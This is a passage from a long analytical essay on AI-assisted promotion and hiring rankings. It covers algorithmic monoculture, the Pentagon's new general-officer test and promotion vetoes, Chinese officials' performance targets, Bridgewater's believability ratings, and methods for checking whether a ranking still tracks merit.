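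Growing similarity among senior staff is what the institution wants if the shared trait is merit, and people who think alike may work together more easily. It becomes a problem when the shared trait raises a candidate's ranking but is unrelated to merit, because the seniors who could notice this owe their own promotions to it.

### One model for many institutions

In the three-promotion example, every level relied on the same model, so a candidate it underrated never got a second opinion. The same can happen across institutions under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same algorithm or closely related ones. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesized that even sharing components makes outcomes more alike. General language models make such monoculture likely, because thousands of managers now consult the same few systems.

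The best data come from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screened about 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers using short online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The models therefore favored applicants who resembled current staff, much as a model trained on past promotions favors employees who resemble those already promoted.

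Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, a higher share than if the models' recommendations had been independent. The researchers estimated that applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the recommendations were independent. They also reanalysed an older experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that total rejection was about as common as it would be if the decisions were independent.

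Even so, when Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of the models score a random sample of applicants, each applicant was rated acceptable by at least 52 of them. The models differed because each employer had supplied its own staff as examples. If employers shared a chatbot and used a generic prompt, their scores would probably differ less.

Organizations that all rely on the same model can all end up worse off, even when the model is better than each one's own judgment. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this for firms that take turns hiring from the same group of candidates. Each firm does best by using the more accurate shared ranking, whatever the others do. But firms with separate rankings make different mistakes, and they can hire better people overall.

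Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who misses out but not how many. This applies directly to armed forces, where the law caps the number of colonels. They add that people's errors overlap too, which weakens the case for leaving decisions to many separate judges.

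A single system can also combine many opinions. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a shared ranking that averaged every firm's estimates did better than separate rankings, which did better than an ordinary shared one. The three boards with unrelated tastes give a similar result. If all three rated every entrant and the institution selected once, by average rating, those chosen would average about 1.7 on merit, compared with 1.5 after three promotions in a row. But the institution would have to collect three sets of independent judgments, and it would lose the chance to watch people in the intermediate jobs.

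The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a monoculture explores too little. If everyone relies on the same early evidence, a good candidate with an unlucky start may never get another chance. In their simulations, separate systems did better on this unless the shared system had pooled all the available information at the start.

### What can keep the upper ranks varied

Outside hires can bring back traits that internal selection has removed, but only if they come from somewhere that selects differently. The armed forces can hardly do this, since almost everyone joins at the bottom. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) assumed that the outside candidates for senior jobs were mostly men, 55% at the second level of a large company and 85% for chief executive. Hiring from that pool could add to the effect of biased ratings. A firm that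 recruits directors from rivals that use the same ranking software would have a similar problem.

A war or a new market can change an institution's mission and break the link between a trait and success. The old favourites may then perform no better than their peers, and others may get a chance to prove themselves. But the institution can choose only from those who stayed, and in the example with one unchanging score, almost nobody near the top has below-average visibility. If the new mission requires quiet specialists, an up-or-out system may have dismissed them years earlier.

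Separate career paths, each with its own board and idea of merit, help keep different kinds of people in the institution, but they do so at the top only if more than one path leads there. Robison-Cox and colleagues simulated a company divided into line jobs, which run the main business, and staff jobs, which support it. Even without biased ratings, the division reduced women to between 25% and 30% of chief executives. When bias accounted for 5% of the ratings, their share fell to between 5% and 10%.

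Competition can also help. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if every other firm relies on the same algorithm, a firm can profit by gathering different information and hiring the good people the algorithm misses. This is plausible for software engineers but much less so for infantry majors, who can't seek command of a battalion in another army.

AI might also find people whom boards overlook. A model that averages out the effects of harsh or careless raters will find some of them, but mostly the kind of people boards already like. Finding other kinds of people requires a different criterion. At the sales firms, for example, workers who had shared credit with more colleagues tended to become better managers, yet the firms didn't consistently promote them. A model trained on subordinates' later sales could have identified these workers, but it would have become less reliable once salespeople learned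 to add colleagues' names to their deals.

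## Who chooses what the system rewards

Before the sales firms could train a model on team sales, someone would have had to decide that team sales were what the firms wanted from a manager. Every ranking system depends on several such decisions. Some look like technical details, so people with no formal say over promotion often end up making them.

### Where a goal enters the system

| Decision | Effect | Who usually makes it |
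|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Sets what the model counts as success | The data team, often because only one set of records exists |
| Weights | Set how much each quality counts | The training process in a learned model, or an official in a points system |
| Prompt | Tells a language model what to look for | The manager typing it, or a vendor that built it into a product |
| Excluded data | Removes whole kinds of evidence | Developers, often with lawyers |
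| Override | Lets a person's judgment replace the score | The board or manager, then the leaders above them |

The Army's data scientists made two of these decisions when they chose AutoCSL's training scores and its three inputs, which leave out subordinates' opinions.

A single vendor can make nearly all of these decisions. An employer that buys a finished product usually gets the vendor's model, prompt and exclusions, and sometimes its criterion too. The vendor wants customers to renew, and managers are more likely to be happy with scores that match their existing opinions. If the vendor adjusts its product to reduce complaints, the scores may therefore end up matching managers' preferences without anyone having chosen that goal.

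Overrides come last, so they can cancel everything before them. They can also change later versions of the model, depending on which decisions the developers use as training data.

### A new test for a first star

The Pentagon is changing what it looks for in new generals and admirals. On 20 May 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered a new measure of "joint warfighting ability" for evaluating officers and sergeants. Schogol (2026), in *Hegseth directs ‘joint warfighting ability’ be considered for officer, NCO promotions*, reported that the memo called for "objective, data-driven metrics" but did not define the ability. Eight days later Anthony Tata, the under secretary for personnel, set up a team to design a test for colonels and Navy captains seeking their first star. Hegseth announced the test, the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, on 22 September.

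The test puts officers in a combat scenario and assesses whether they can analyse the fight, communicate a plan, adapt to an enemy and make the decisions needed to win. *Pentagon to require testing for generals before promotion* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Human Events that relies partly on Fox News, describes six versions, one for each service and one for the Joint Staff. They range from online simulations to in-person wargames. The results will be used alongside existing promotion measures, starting with promotions for fiscal year 2027.

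AI's role in the evaluation is unclear. *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of an article in The Hill, lists "AI-enabled evaluations" among the formats, along with written exams, digital wargames and interactive simulations. The software might play the enemy while human assessors judge the officer's decisions, or it might grade the decisions itself, in which case its prompt or training data would help define good generalship. The evaluation is better evidence of how leaders change a standard than of how AI ranks people.

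Stuart Scheller, the Pentagon adviser who chairs the committee behind the test, has a reasonable argument for it. He told Fox News that people learn they need only convince their boss that they are the best, which is different from being the best. Psychologists have made a similar complaint about contaminated ratings since the 1940s. A scenario that doesn't depend on a boss's opinion could supply evidence that the file lacks.

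The test could also fail to measure skills that some officers need. Hegseth called it an "objective equalizer" because the scenario responds only to operational decisions under pressure, but many one-star officers run supply, budgets or personnel. The harm depends on how much weight promotion boards give the result, which the Pentagon does not appear to have published. If boards used it only to break ties, it would change few promotions, but if they required a passing score, it could end a very good logistician's chances.

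Not all outside experts were hostile to the plan. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Task & Purpose that it was "an evolution of current law and policy". A 1986 law already requires future generals to serve in a joint assignment, a post involving more than one service, currently for at least 22 months. She said that some treat this as box-checking. Hendrick Simoes, a retired Navy senior chief with long experience of ranking boards, was more worried about access. He told Schogol that some career fields offer fewer joint assignments than others, and that a quick rollout could create new barriers for people who thought they were competitive.

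Congressional critics focused on who controls the test. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Cisneros (2026), 15 members asked Tata to name everyone on the design team and explain what role serving generals and admirals would have in approving the criteria. They also asked what legal authority allowed Scheller, a former lieutenant colonel, to lead work on a standard for ranks above his own.

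The objection to Scheller's rank seems weak, because designing a test and commanding a division take different skills. An outsider may even be useful, since generals would tend to design a test that people like themselves pass. But an outsider appointed by the defense secretary's staff depends on that staff, so replacing the generals removes their bias but may introduce another.

### Overrides and the suspicion of loyalty tests

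The critics' suspicion comes largely from Hegseth's use of the override. In spring 2026 the Navy sent up a list of 31 officers for promotion to one-star admiral. The Navy secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved it, according to the Daily Herald. Hegseth blocked nine of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth blocks one-star promotions as Pentagon claims evidence of meritocracy* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Three of the nine were women, two were Black men and four were white men. Defense secretaries may intervene for cause, but the newspaper described his doing so here as unusual. Cisneros and his colleagues put the total number of officers blocked across the services at 22 in a year.

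Hegseth's reasons for blocking them are disputed. An unnamed official told NPR (2026) that he had been weeding out senior officers "deemed ideologically incompatible". Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, told NPR the reporting was "fake news" and that promotions were "apolitical and unbiased". In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Schatz, senators have since asked the Pentagon's inspector general for the criteria used in the removals, and whether officers' public statements or attendance at approved events played a part.

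None of this required a ranking system, but a ranking system could learn from it. Suppose the Navy trains a model on that year's results. If the developers count the 22 officers who went forward as successes and everyone else as failures, the nine blocked officers become examples of weak records, even though a board of admirals had picked them. If the nine share a trait that shows in their files, the model may mark down other officers who have it. Training on the board's original list would avoid this. The choice between the two lists looks like a detail of data preparation, and a junior analyst might well make it.

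### Promotion targets in China

China's party-state has used promotion criteria to steer officials on a far larger scale, and for decades it did so without AI. The Communist Party controls local leaders' careers, and their superiors set them numerical targets. Some are veto targets, and failing one, such as public order, can cancel an official's other achievements.

Li and Zhou's *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005) is the best-known evidence that economic growth was rewarded. It follows 254 leaders in 28 provinces from 1979 to 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to win promotion and less likely to lose their posts, and average growth over a leader's tenure mattered more than growth in a single year. That pattern fits a deliberate reward for growth, but it would also appear if the party sent people it already favoured to provinces that were about to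 do well.

Shih, Adolph and Liu challenged the finding in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). They studied who rose within the party's Central Committee and found that education, provincial revenue collection and ties to senior leaders helped, but found no sign that strong growth did. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes, since party rank is not the same as government office. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, found that strong growth mainly helped provincial leaders who had ties to the top. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, found that economic performance counted for more at lower levels of government than at higher ones.

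Growth probably helped officials' careers, but less near the top, where personal ties mattered more. A published target for junior officials can apparently exist alongside private discretion over senior ones.

The targets also affected what officials reported. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), Wallace compared provinces' reported economic growth with their electricity use, which is harder to fake. The gap widened in years when a province changed its leaders, as one would expect if officials inflated growth when it mattered most for their careers.

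From 2006 the central government also made environmental targets binding, including a 10% cut in two major pollutants over five years. One was chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic pollution in water. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015), in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders*, studied rivers near provincial boundaries, where officials had had little reason to clean up because the pollution flowed on to their neighbours. After the criteria changed, the targeted pollution fell there, but heavy metals, which were not in the targets, did not.

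He, Wang and Zhang found an even narrower response in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (2020). A monitoring station detects only what enters the river upstream of it, so officials had a reason to be strict with factories just above a station and lenient with those just below. Polluting factories just upstream emitted at least 57% less organic pollution than those just downstream. The upstream factories were also at least 24% less productive, which suggests that the rules were costly and that officials enforced them mainly where stations would measure the results.

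China's experience supports both sides of the argument about central criteria. The central government changed what it rewarded, and officials across the country changed their behaviour within a few years, which benefited people living along those rivers. But officials responded to the measurement at least as much as to the aim behind it, and Beijing could not prevent that by decree.

### Bridgewater's believability ratings

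Bridgewater Associates, the American hedge fund that Ray Dalio founded in 1975, tried to compute whose opinion deserved the most weight. Employees used an app to rate one another on dozens of qualities, often during meetings. Software combined these ratings with other data into a profile of each person, including "believability" scores for different subjects, and the firm used the profiles when matching people to jobs. Votes counted for more when they came from people with higher believability scores. Dalio argued in *Principles* (2017) that this was fairer than letting the boss decide or giving everyone an equal vote.

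Weighting ratings by believability is sensible if believability reflects competence, but it can be circular, because people judged believable get more say in who else is believable. In an invented example, nine colleagues each rate an analyst 7 out of 10 and the founder rates her 3. Her plain average is 6.6, but it falls to 5.0 if the founder's rating counts as much as the other nine combined. Her ratings of other people then count for less, so the founder's opinion of her also affects their scores.

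Rob Copeland, a journalist who covered the firm for years, reported in *The Fund* (2023) that Bridgewater adjusted the system in Dalio's favour. By his account, when the ratings no longer put Dalio at the top in important categories, staff made him the baseline for believability so that colleagues' criticism could not lower his score. Dalio has dismissed the book as sensational and inaccurate. Copeland relied heavily on interviews with former employees, some of whom presumably left unhappy, and outsiders can't inspect the software to check his account.

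Nobody disputes that Dalio's own principles shaped the qualities that employees rated, so the system rewarded agreement with his view of a good employee even if no one adjusted the scores. If the adjustment did happen, employees could not easily have noticed it by looking at their own profiles.

### How a small weight can redirect many careers

Critics of centralisation worry that a single score lets a few people redirect thousands of careers without persuading anyone. They would need to change very little, as a worked example shows. Suppose an institution promotes the top 1,000 of 10,000 candidates on a single score. Its leaders then add a measure of loyalty to themselves, unrelated to the old score, and weight it at 20% and the old score at 80%. Both measures follow a bell curve with the same spread.

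About 170 of the 1,000 names change, although the new scores correlate at .97 with the old ones and a routine comparison would look reassuring. The share of promoted people with below-average loyalty falls from half to about a third, and it keeps falling if later promotions use the same formula.

Suppose that 100 separate boards each promote ten people, and the leaders persuade ten of the boards to apply the same weight. Only about 17 of the 1,000 promotions would change. If each board has five members, the leaders would also need the cooperation of at least 50 people, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist.

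This kind of favouritism is also harder to see in a formula than in a veto. When Hegseth blocked nine Navy officers, reporters could count them, and members of Congress could ask for reasons. The 170 people in the example would just have scored slightly too low. The formula doesn't need an item called loyalty either, because a model could get much the same result from past postings, attendance at certain events or phrases that favoured bosses use.

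The argument depends on four assumptions: that leaders can change the formula on their own, that the record contains some evidence of loyalty, that boards follow the score, and that boards would otherwise be fairly independent. The last is doubtful in armed forces, where civilian leaders already give boards written instructions and board members share many preferences. The Pentagon is also some way from a single score, because the Joint Warfighter Evaluation has six versions and the services have separate evaluation systems.

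### Whether explicit goals are easier to correct

Defenders of central scoring reply that a written goal is easier to find and fix than the habits of a hundred boards. Anyone who sees that a formula gives loyalty a 20% weight can object immediately. Boards never wrote down their preference for visible candidates, and psychologists needed decades of data to estimate how much of a rating comes from the rater. An institution can also correct a formula in a day, while boards' habits may persist through several generations of members.

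Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, made this case for military personnel decisions. They built a tool that lets users audit an algorithm, constrain it to meet a fairness goal and see how much accuracy is lost by doing so. They tried it on a hypothetical promotion model. They did not think leaving decisions to humans alone was preferable, because nobody can audit or constrain a board in the same way.

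They also found that the Pentagon's goals were too vague to express mathematically. It wanted careers free of discrimination, promotion on merit and a force that represented the country, but an algorithm usually can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. Somebody has to choose between them, and the best feature of an explicit system may be that it forces them to choose openly. The choice can also be reversed. Hegseth has since attacked promotion based on race or "gender quotas", and the same kind of tool could serve his priorities as easily as the priorities of 2023.

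An Army case offers some evidence that explicit results make interference easier to catch. In December 2024 the Army relieved Charles Hamilton, a four-star general, after an inspector general's inquiry into his efforts to help a particular officer through the battalion command programme. Task & Purpose described the resulting controversy. The officer's assessment results were on record, so investigators could compare them with what Hamilton wanted. If he had lobbied an old-style board privately, they might have had nothing to compare. But Hamilton's superiors supported the standard he was interfering with, and an inspector general is less likely to catch the people who set the standard.

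The reply therefore assumes that the written goal is the real one, and that someone outside the leaders' control can see the criterion, weights, prompts and exclusions, has the data to test them, and can force a change. Outsiders may lack that access even when the formula is explicit. Houston's teachers, for example, could not check the formula behind their scores. The defenders have the better argument where outsiders can read the formula and rerun it on old files, but the critics do where only its owners can inspect it, because a single formula then determines everyone's score and is as hard to examine as a private preference.

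## Tests that show whether a ranking still tracks merit

Anyone who can read a scoring formula and rerun it on old files can find out what it rewards. To learn whether the people it picks do the higher job well, they need post-promotion evidence that the score has not influenced.

### Keeping the scores secret

AT&T, the American telephone company, ran probably the cleanest test of this kind. In its Management Progress Study, which began in 1956, psychologists put 422 male managers through an assessment centre and kept the results from the company, so no boss could promote or coach a man because of a high rating.

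The assessors predicted which men would reach middle management within ten years. In a 1974 book, Douglas Bray, who led the study, and two colleagues reported that after eight years 64% of the graduates predicted to reach that level had done so, compared with 32% of the other graduates. Among men without a degree, the figures were 40% and 9%.

Nobody at AT&T could have produced those gaps by acting on the ratings. But the study still measured success by advancement, so Klimoski and Strickland's objection applies. AT&T's bosses and the psychologists may have liked the same kind of man. *Study Bray & Howard (1983)*, a summary in the World Database of Happiness, reports that the study had also lost 37% of its participants by the last follow-up. Of the 266 men who remained, about 44% were on the lowest two of seven management levels, 38% were on the third and 18% were higher. If the best men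 had left for better jobs, or the company had pushed out the weakest, those 266 would not represent the original group.

An institution could run the same test on AI fairly cheaply, though the main drawback is the wait for results. It would have the AI score every candidate for a year or two, keep the scores sealed while its boards decide without them, and compare the scores with performance several years later.

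### Correcting for the people who were passed over

Even with secret scores, the institution sees only how the promoted people perform. Their scores are usually more alike than those of the whole field, and small differences in score can't explain much of the difference in performance. The correlation among the promoted is therefore too low, an effect that psychologists call range restriction. The standard correction is

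corrected validity = *r* × *u* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

Here *r* is the correlation among those promoted, and *u* is the spread of scores among all candidates divided by the spread among those promoted. With *r* = .20 and *u* = 2, the corrected validity is .38. Promoting the top quarter of candidates strictly by score would give a *u* of about 2.

The formula assumes that the score has the same relationship with performance among all candidates as among the promoted. If scores and performance both have a variance of 1 among the promoted, and their correlation is .20, the score explains 0.04 of the variance in performance and other things explain 0.96. Among all candidates, the standard deviation of scores is twice as large, so the score's contribution rises to (0.2 × 2)² = 0.16, while the other things still contribute 0.96. The score then explains 0.16 out of 1.12, and the correlation is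 the square root of that fraction, .38.

*Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of the American tests for graduate school, lists the assumptions behind this step, including a straight-line relationship and equal scatter around the line at every score. An army can't check either assumption for officers it never promoted. The paper also criticizes researchers for readily applying corrections that raise validity while neglecting those that lower it, such as the one for a formula's tendency to do worse on new people. A developer selling a ranking system would be tempted to do the same.

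The correlation among promoted staff also depends on how the board chose them. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) simulated university admissions and found that correlations among admitted students depended as much on the selection process as on any causal link. A board that promotes low scorers only when they have some other strength will weaken the correlation further, and the simple formula can't correct for that.

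### The dispute over how much to correct

For decades, psychologists probably corrected too much. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the source of the *u* values. Researchers could calculate *u* only in studies that had tested job applicants, but they applied it to every study, and about 80% of the studies had tested current employees. Those employees had got their jobs by some other method, such as an interview, so their test scores usually varied almost as much as applicants' scores.

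If an employer hires the top quarter of applicants on an interview that correlates at .50 with the test, the spread of test scores shrinks by only about 10%. Correcting for that shrinkage raises a correlation of .20 to roughly .22, instead of the .38 it would reach if the employer had selected on the test itself.

The table compares Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimates, long the standard, with the revised ones. It includes updates reported in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The figures are for overall job performance and come mostly from research on hiring.

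| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | – |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | – |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 | – |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .23 |
| Assessment centres | .37 | .29 | .33 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | – |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | – |

The update for assessment centres uses no new evidence about them, unlike the update for cognitive ability, which comes from 113 studies conducted this century. Psychologists also correct for error in performance ratings by dividing by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so less reliable ratings produce a higher corrected estimate. Sackett and colleagues had assumed a reliability of .60, then learned that it averages .46 for managers, and that change alone raised the estimate for assessment centres by 14%.

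A method's validity in a particular setting can also differ widely from its average. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of structured interviews between .18 and .66 across the middle 80% of settings. They had no comparable body of results for AI-based methods.

Critics soon objected that the revision goes too far the other way. Ones and Viswesvaran argued that cognitive tests show similar raw validity among applicants and current employees, which would imply similar restriction in both groups. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* disputes that inference. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, called the new ranking "flawed and misleading" because the differences between methods might reflect restriction that Sackett's team did not correct for. In a study of consumers rather than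 staff, Fine (2025) found that one assessment's validity did not differ significantly between applicants and existing customers at two financial institutions.

There is still wide disagreement over how much to increase raw correlations. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* reports that one side favours increases of up to 30% and the other favours 30% to more than 70%. A raw correlation of .20 could therefore mean anything from .20 to .34 or more.

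An institution that ranks its own members can avoid much of this argument, because it has everyone's scores and can calculate *u* directly. It should certainly do so once boards start using the score. Sackett's team accepts that restriction can matter when the basis for selection correlates above .70 with the test and the institution picks a tenth of the field or fewer. In the earlier example, when a board averaged the model's score into its own ratings, the resulting ratings correlated .93 with that score. When a board weighs several measures at once, a correction that uses all of them works better than the simple formula, according to *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance*, a study of medical schools.

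### What to record after a promotion

No correction helps if the criterion is contaminated. The most useful outcomes don't depend on the opinions of the people who decided the promotion. An institution could compare a team's results with its results under earlier leaders, ask subordinates to rate the new leader, and track whether good subordinates stay.

These outcomes are all flawed measures, because results depend on the mission, subordinates may reward a lenient boss, and people resign for private reasons. But the flaws differ, so if a score predicts all of the outcomes, a single source of bias is unlikely to be the reason. Whoever records the outcomes should not know the score, because expectations can affect the result, as in Eden's experiments.

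The US Army's research on cadets comes fairly close to this design, though it concerns entry to the officer corps, not promotion. Legree and colleagues used the order-of-merit score the Army calculates for cadets from about 20 kinds of information, including grades, fitness tests and ratings of leadership. Researchers asked supervisors for confidential ratings of the same people as officers, on average about four years after they were commissioned. Among 767 officers, the score correlated at .31 with the supervisors' ratings. Its leadership component correlated at .25, fitness at .09 and academic results at .05.

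The study's headline figure of .37 is a little high because it comes from fitting 21 predictors, including personality scales, to 533 officers. The study's own adjustment for the number of predictors lowers it to about .32.

The ratings limit what we can conclude from the .31. Supervisors rated eight aspects of performance, including writing, physical fitness and self-control, yet a single general factor accounted for 73% of the variation. Good officers may be good at nearly everything, or supervisors may form one overall impression and repeat it in all eight ratings. The Army had also used the cadet score to help decide who went on active duty and who got critical posts, so some high scorers may have done well because they got better opportunities.

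*Investigating Army Officer Classification* (Ford, Russell and colleagues, 2021) supplemented the ratings with administrative records, including awards, repeated training courses and departures from the service. The study had good data on 2,717 of 33,613 officers commissioned over seven years. Leadership scores from cadet training were the most consistent predictor of performance, but a test of leadership knowledge counted in an officer's favour in some groups of branches and against the officer in others. A score that works across the whole army may therefore fail in one branch, which may have too few officers to detect the failure. The study had 318 military intelligence officers but only 15 in cyber, and a correlation based on 15 people has a margin of error of about .5 either way.

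Both studies also support checking the tests used to award cadet scholarships against the cadet score instead of later performance. This saves years of waiting, but the cadet score has a correlation of only .31 with the later ratings, so the two share about a tenth of their variation. A new test could predict the cadet score well without predicting later performance.

### Cutoffs, lotteries and units outside the system

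Comparing candidates just above a cutoff with those just below it can separate what the promotion did for people from what they brought to the job, which correlations can't do. Dee and Wyckoff used this method to study Washington's teachers. The two groups are almost equal near the cutoff, so a sharp difference in their later careers comes mostly from the promotion. With many such comparisons, the army could estimate how much of the later gap between the files of the two majors who scored 81 and 80 came from promoting one of them. The method doesn't test whether the score ranks people correctly, because those below the cutoff never do the higher job.

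An institution can test the ranking directly by holding a lottery where the board and the model disagree. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 promotions and each has its own list for the other 20. The institution draws lots to decide which list fills each of those 20 places, then compares how the two groups' teams perform. If the teams led by the board's choices do better, the model is ranking these candidates badly, even if it closely matches past decisions.

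An institution that draws lots among candidates with nearly equal scores can test whether qualities the score leaves out, such as how subordinates rated the winners, predict the winners' performance. About 195 winners would be enough to detect a correlation of .20. The score itself varies too little within such a group for a useful test.

Neither kind of lottery would detect changes in how everybody behaves. To detect those, an institution can randomly choose some units to keep promoting without the system. If staff in the other units have learned to polish their files and neglect their juniors, the two groups' results should differ. This design measures the effect of the whole system, but it doesn't show which part is responsible, and transfers between units make the comparison less clear.

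The table gives rough numbers for detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Design | What it measures | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Just above and below the cutoff | Effect of promotion on later careers | About 3,100 near the cutoff |
| Lottery where board and model disagree | Whose choices do the job better | About 780 promoted |
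| Random units outside the system | Effect of the whole system | About 1,560 promoted, in 78 units |

The cutoff design needs about four times as many people as a simple lottery because the analysis has to separate the jump at the cutoff from the ordinary trend in scores. The last row assumes 20 promotions per unit and that 5% of the variation in performance is between units.

An institution with 20 disputed places a year would need almost 40 years to complete the lottery. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take only about 125 people, or six years, so a small institution can hope to detect a serious failure but not a slight one. Algorithms that place students in courses are easier to test, because a student gets a grade whichever course the algorithm chooses. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez, 2021) reports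 a test of one such algorithm.

### Signs that a score is drifting

A ranking that passes these tests can still get worse as people adapt to it and the developers retrain the model. Schulker and colleagues noted in 2022 that modern personnel systems can let an institution check validity over time instead of only occasionally.

The most obvious warning is a fall in validity from one cohort to the next, but validity can also fall when the model is as good as before. In the earlier example, the model's score correlated at .55 with merit among all candidates. If the institution promotes the top 20% and could measure merit perfectly, the correlation among those promoted would be .46 while the board decided alone and .36 once the board averaged in the score. The correlation would fall because the people promoted had more similar scores, so the institution has to correct for this range restriction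 before it compares cohorts.

Small cohorts also make validity estimates noisy. Reliably detecting a fall in validity from .30 to .20 takes about 1,380 promoted people in each of the two periods. An institution that promotes 200 people a year would need about seven years of data for each period, and much of the damage would be done by then. It therefore needs quicker signs, even if they are less conclusive.

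If the promotion board agrees with the model's scores more often but team results and retention stay flat, the board may only be deferring to the model. Institutions can also track the people promoted against the model's recommendation. If they used to do worse than the people it recommended and now do better, the model has probably started to miss something.

If average scores rise but results don't improve, this suggests that people have learned to write for the model. The institution can check this by scoring new files with a saved copy of the original model, which removes any effect of retraining. It also needs to save the old inputs. The Army changed its formula for the cadet score so often that Legree and colleagues could not analyse all the components across cohorts.

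The range of career backgrounds among those promoted may narrow before anybody can measure their performance. One index of this range is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each background's share of promotions. If ten backgrounds each supply 10% of those promoted, the index is 10. If one supplies 55% and the other nine supply 5% each, all ten are still present but the index falls to about 3. The institution should also calculate the index for the candidates, because a narrower field would produce the same fall without any fault in the ranking. A new mission can also change which backgrounds are useful, so a falling index is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the ranking has drifted from merit.

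### RAND's framework for the Air Force

Schulker and colleagues recommend that the Air Force run safety tests on any personnel system before using it, covering accuracy, fairness and explainability, and publish acceptable limits for different classes of use. The service could then expand its use of AI by giving the software more influence over a decision or by using it for decisions with higher stakes. The researchers would give priority to tools that summarise written records.

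RAND's *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management* turned these principles into a framework for measuring and improving a system's safety, and tried it on models built for officer promotion and education boards. The wider project showed that such models are feasible and that simple, interpretable ones did about as well as deep learning, so the Air Force would lose little accuracy by requiring explanations.

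But "accuracy" in the promotion trials meant agreement with earlier boards, so a model that copied their preference for visible officers could pass all three tests. It would count as fair if visible officers were equally common in every group, and as explainable if anyone could see which phrases raised the score. The framework also needs a test that compares rankings with performance after promotion, which the published trials did not include.

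In *Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System*, another part of the same RAND project, Calkins, Graham and colleagues (2024) urged the Air Force to start recording how satisfied organisations are with the performance of the officers they receive. These records could provide some of the evidence. They would still reflect a boss's opinion, but that boss could be someone who had no part in the promotion, and the Air Force could collect the opinion before that person saw the score.

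## Human review and the law

A manager's opinion can help to check an AI score if it is given before the manager sees the score. In most institutions, however, a manager or promotion board receives the score first and then reviews it. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. Several laws also rely on human review as a safeguard. Research on how well it works comes mostly from hiring, and shows that people both overrule good advice and follow bad advice.

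### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test whose developer had matched people's answers to their later performance. The test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruiters saw the colours but could hire whomever they preferred.

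The median worker stayed only 99 days, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Adopting the test lengthened stays by roughly a quarter at locations where recruiters overruled it about as often as average, but by only about 9% where they overruled it one standard deviation more often than average.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or hired a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided the count by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants and vacancies, so that recruiters with few green applicants would not seem to make exceptions unusually often. The average rate was 22%. Recruiters whose rate was one standard deviation above that of others at the same location hired people whose time in the job was 6% to 7% shorter.

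Some recruiters might have had good reasons for making exceptions, such as a weak set of green applicants that month. The researchers therefore looked at applicants whom recruiters had passed over and then hired in a later month. The green applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and the yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants also stayed 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but that estimate was too noisy to rely on. Data from the firms that recorded output per hour showed no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

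The main weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned down offers. The result held when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely.

These recruiters probably did not supervise the people they hired. A promotion board or a boss may have watched a candidate for years, which gives them more information to add to a score but also more friendships that could bias them. The hiring test's developer built it using data on later job performance, whereas AutoCSL and PReSS learned from past human judgments of officers, so overruling them would not necessarily do the same harm.

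### Reviewers who followed biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between candidates with résumés of similar quality, some with advice from simulated AI systems. Some of these systems favoured a particular race. People who worked without AI, or with an unbiased system, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. Those with a moderately biased system leaned the same way as its recommendations, according to HR Dive. Those with a severely biased system picked the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time.

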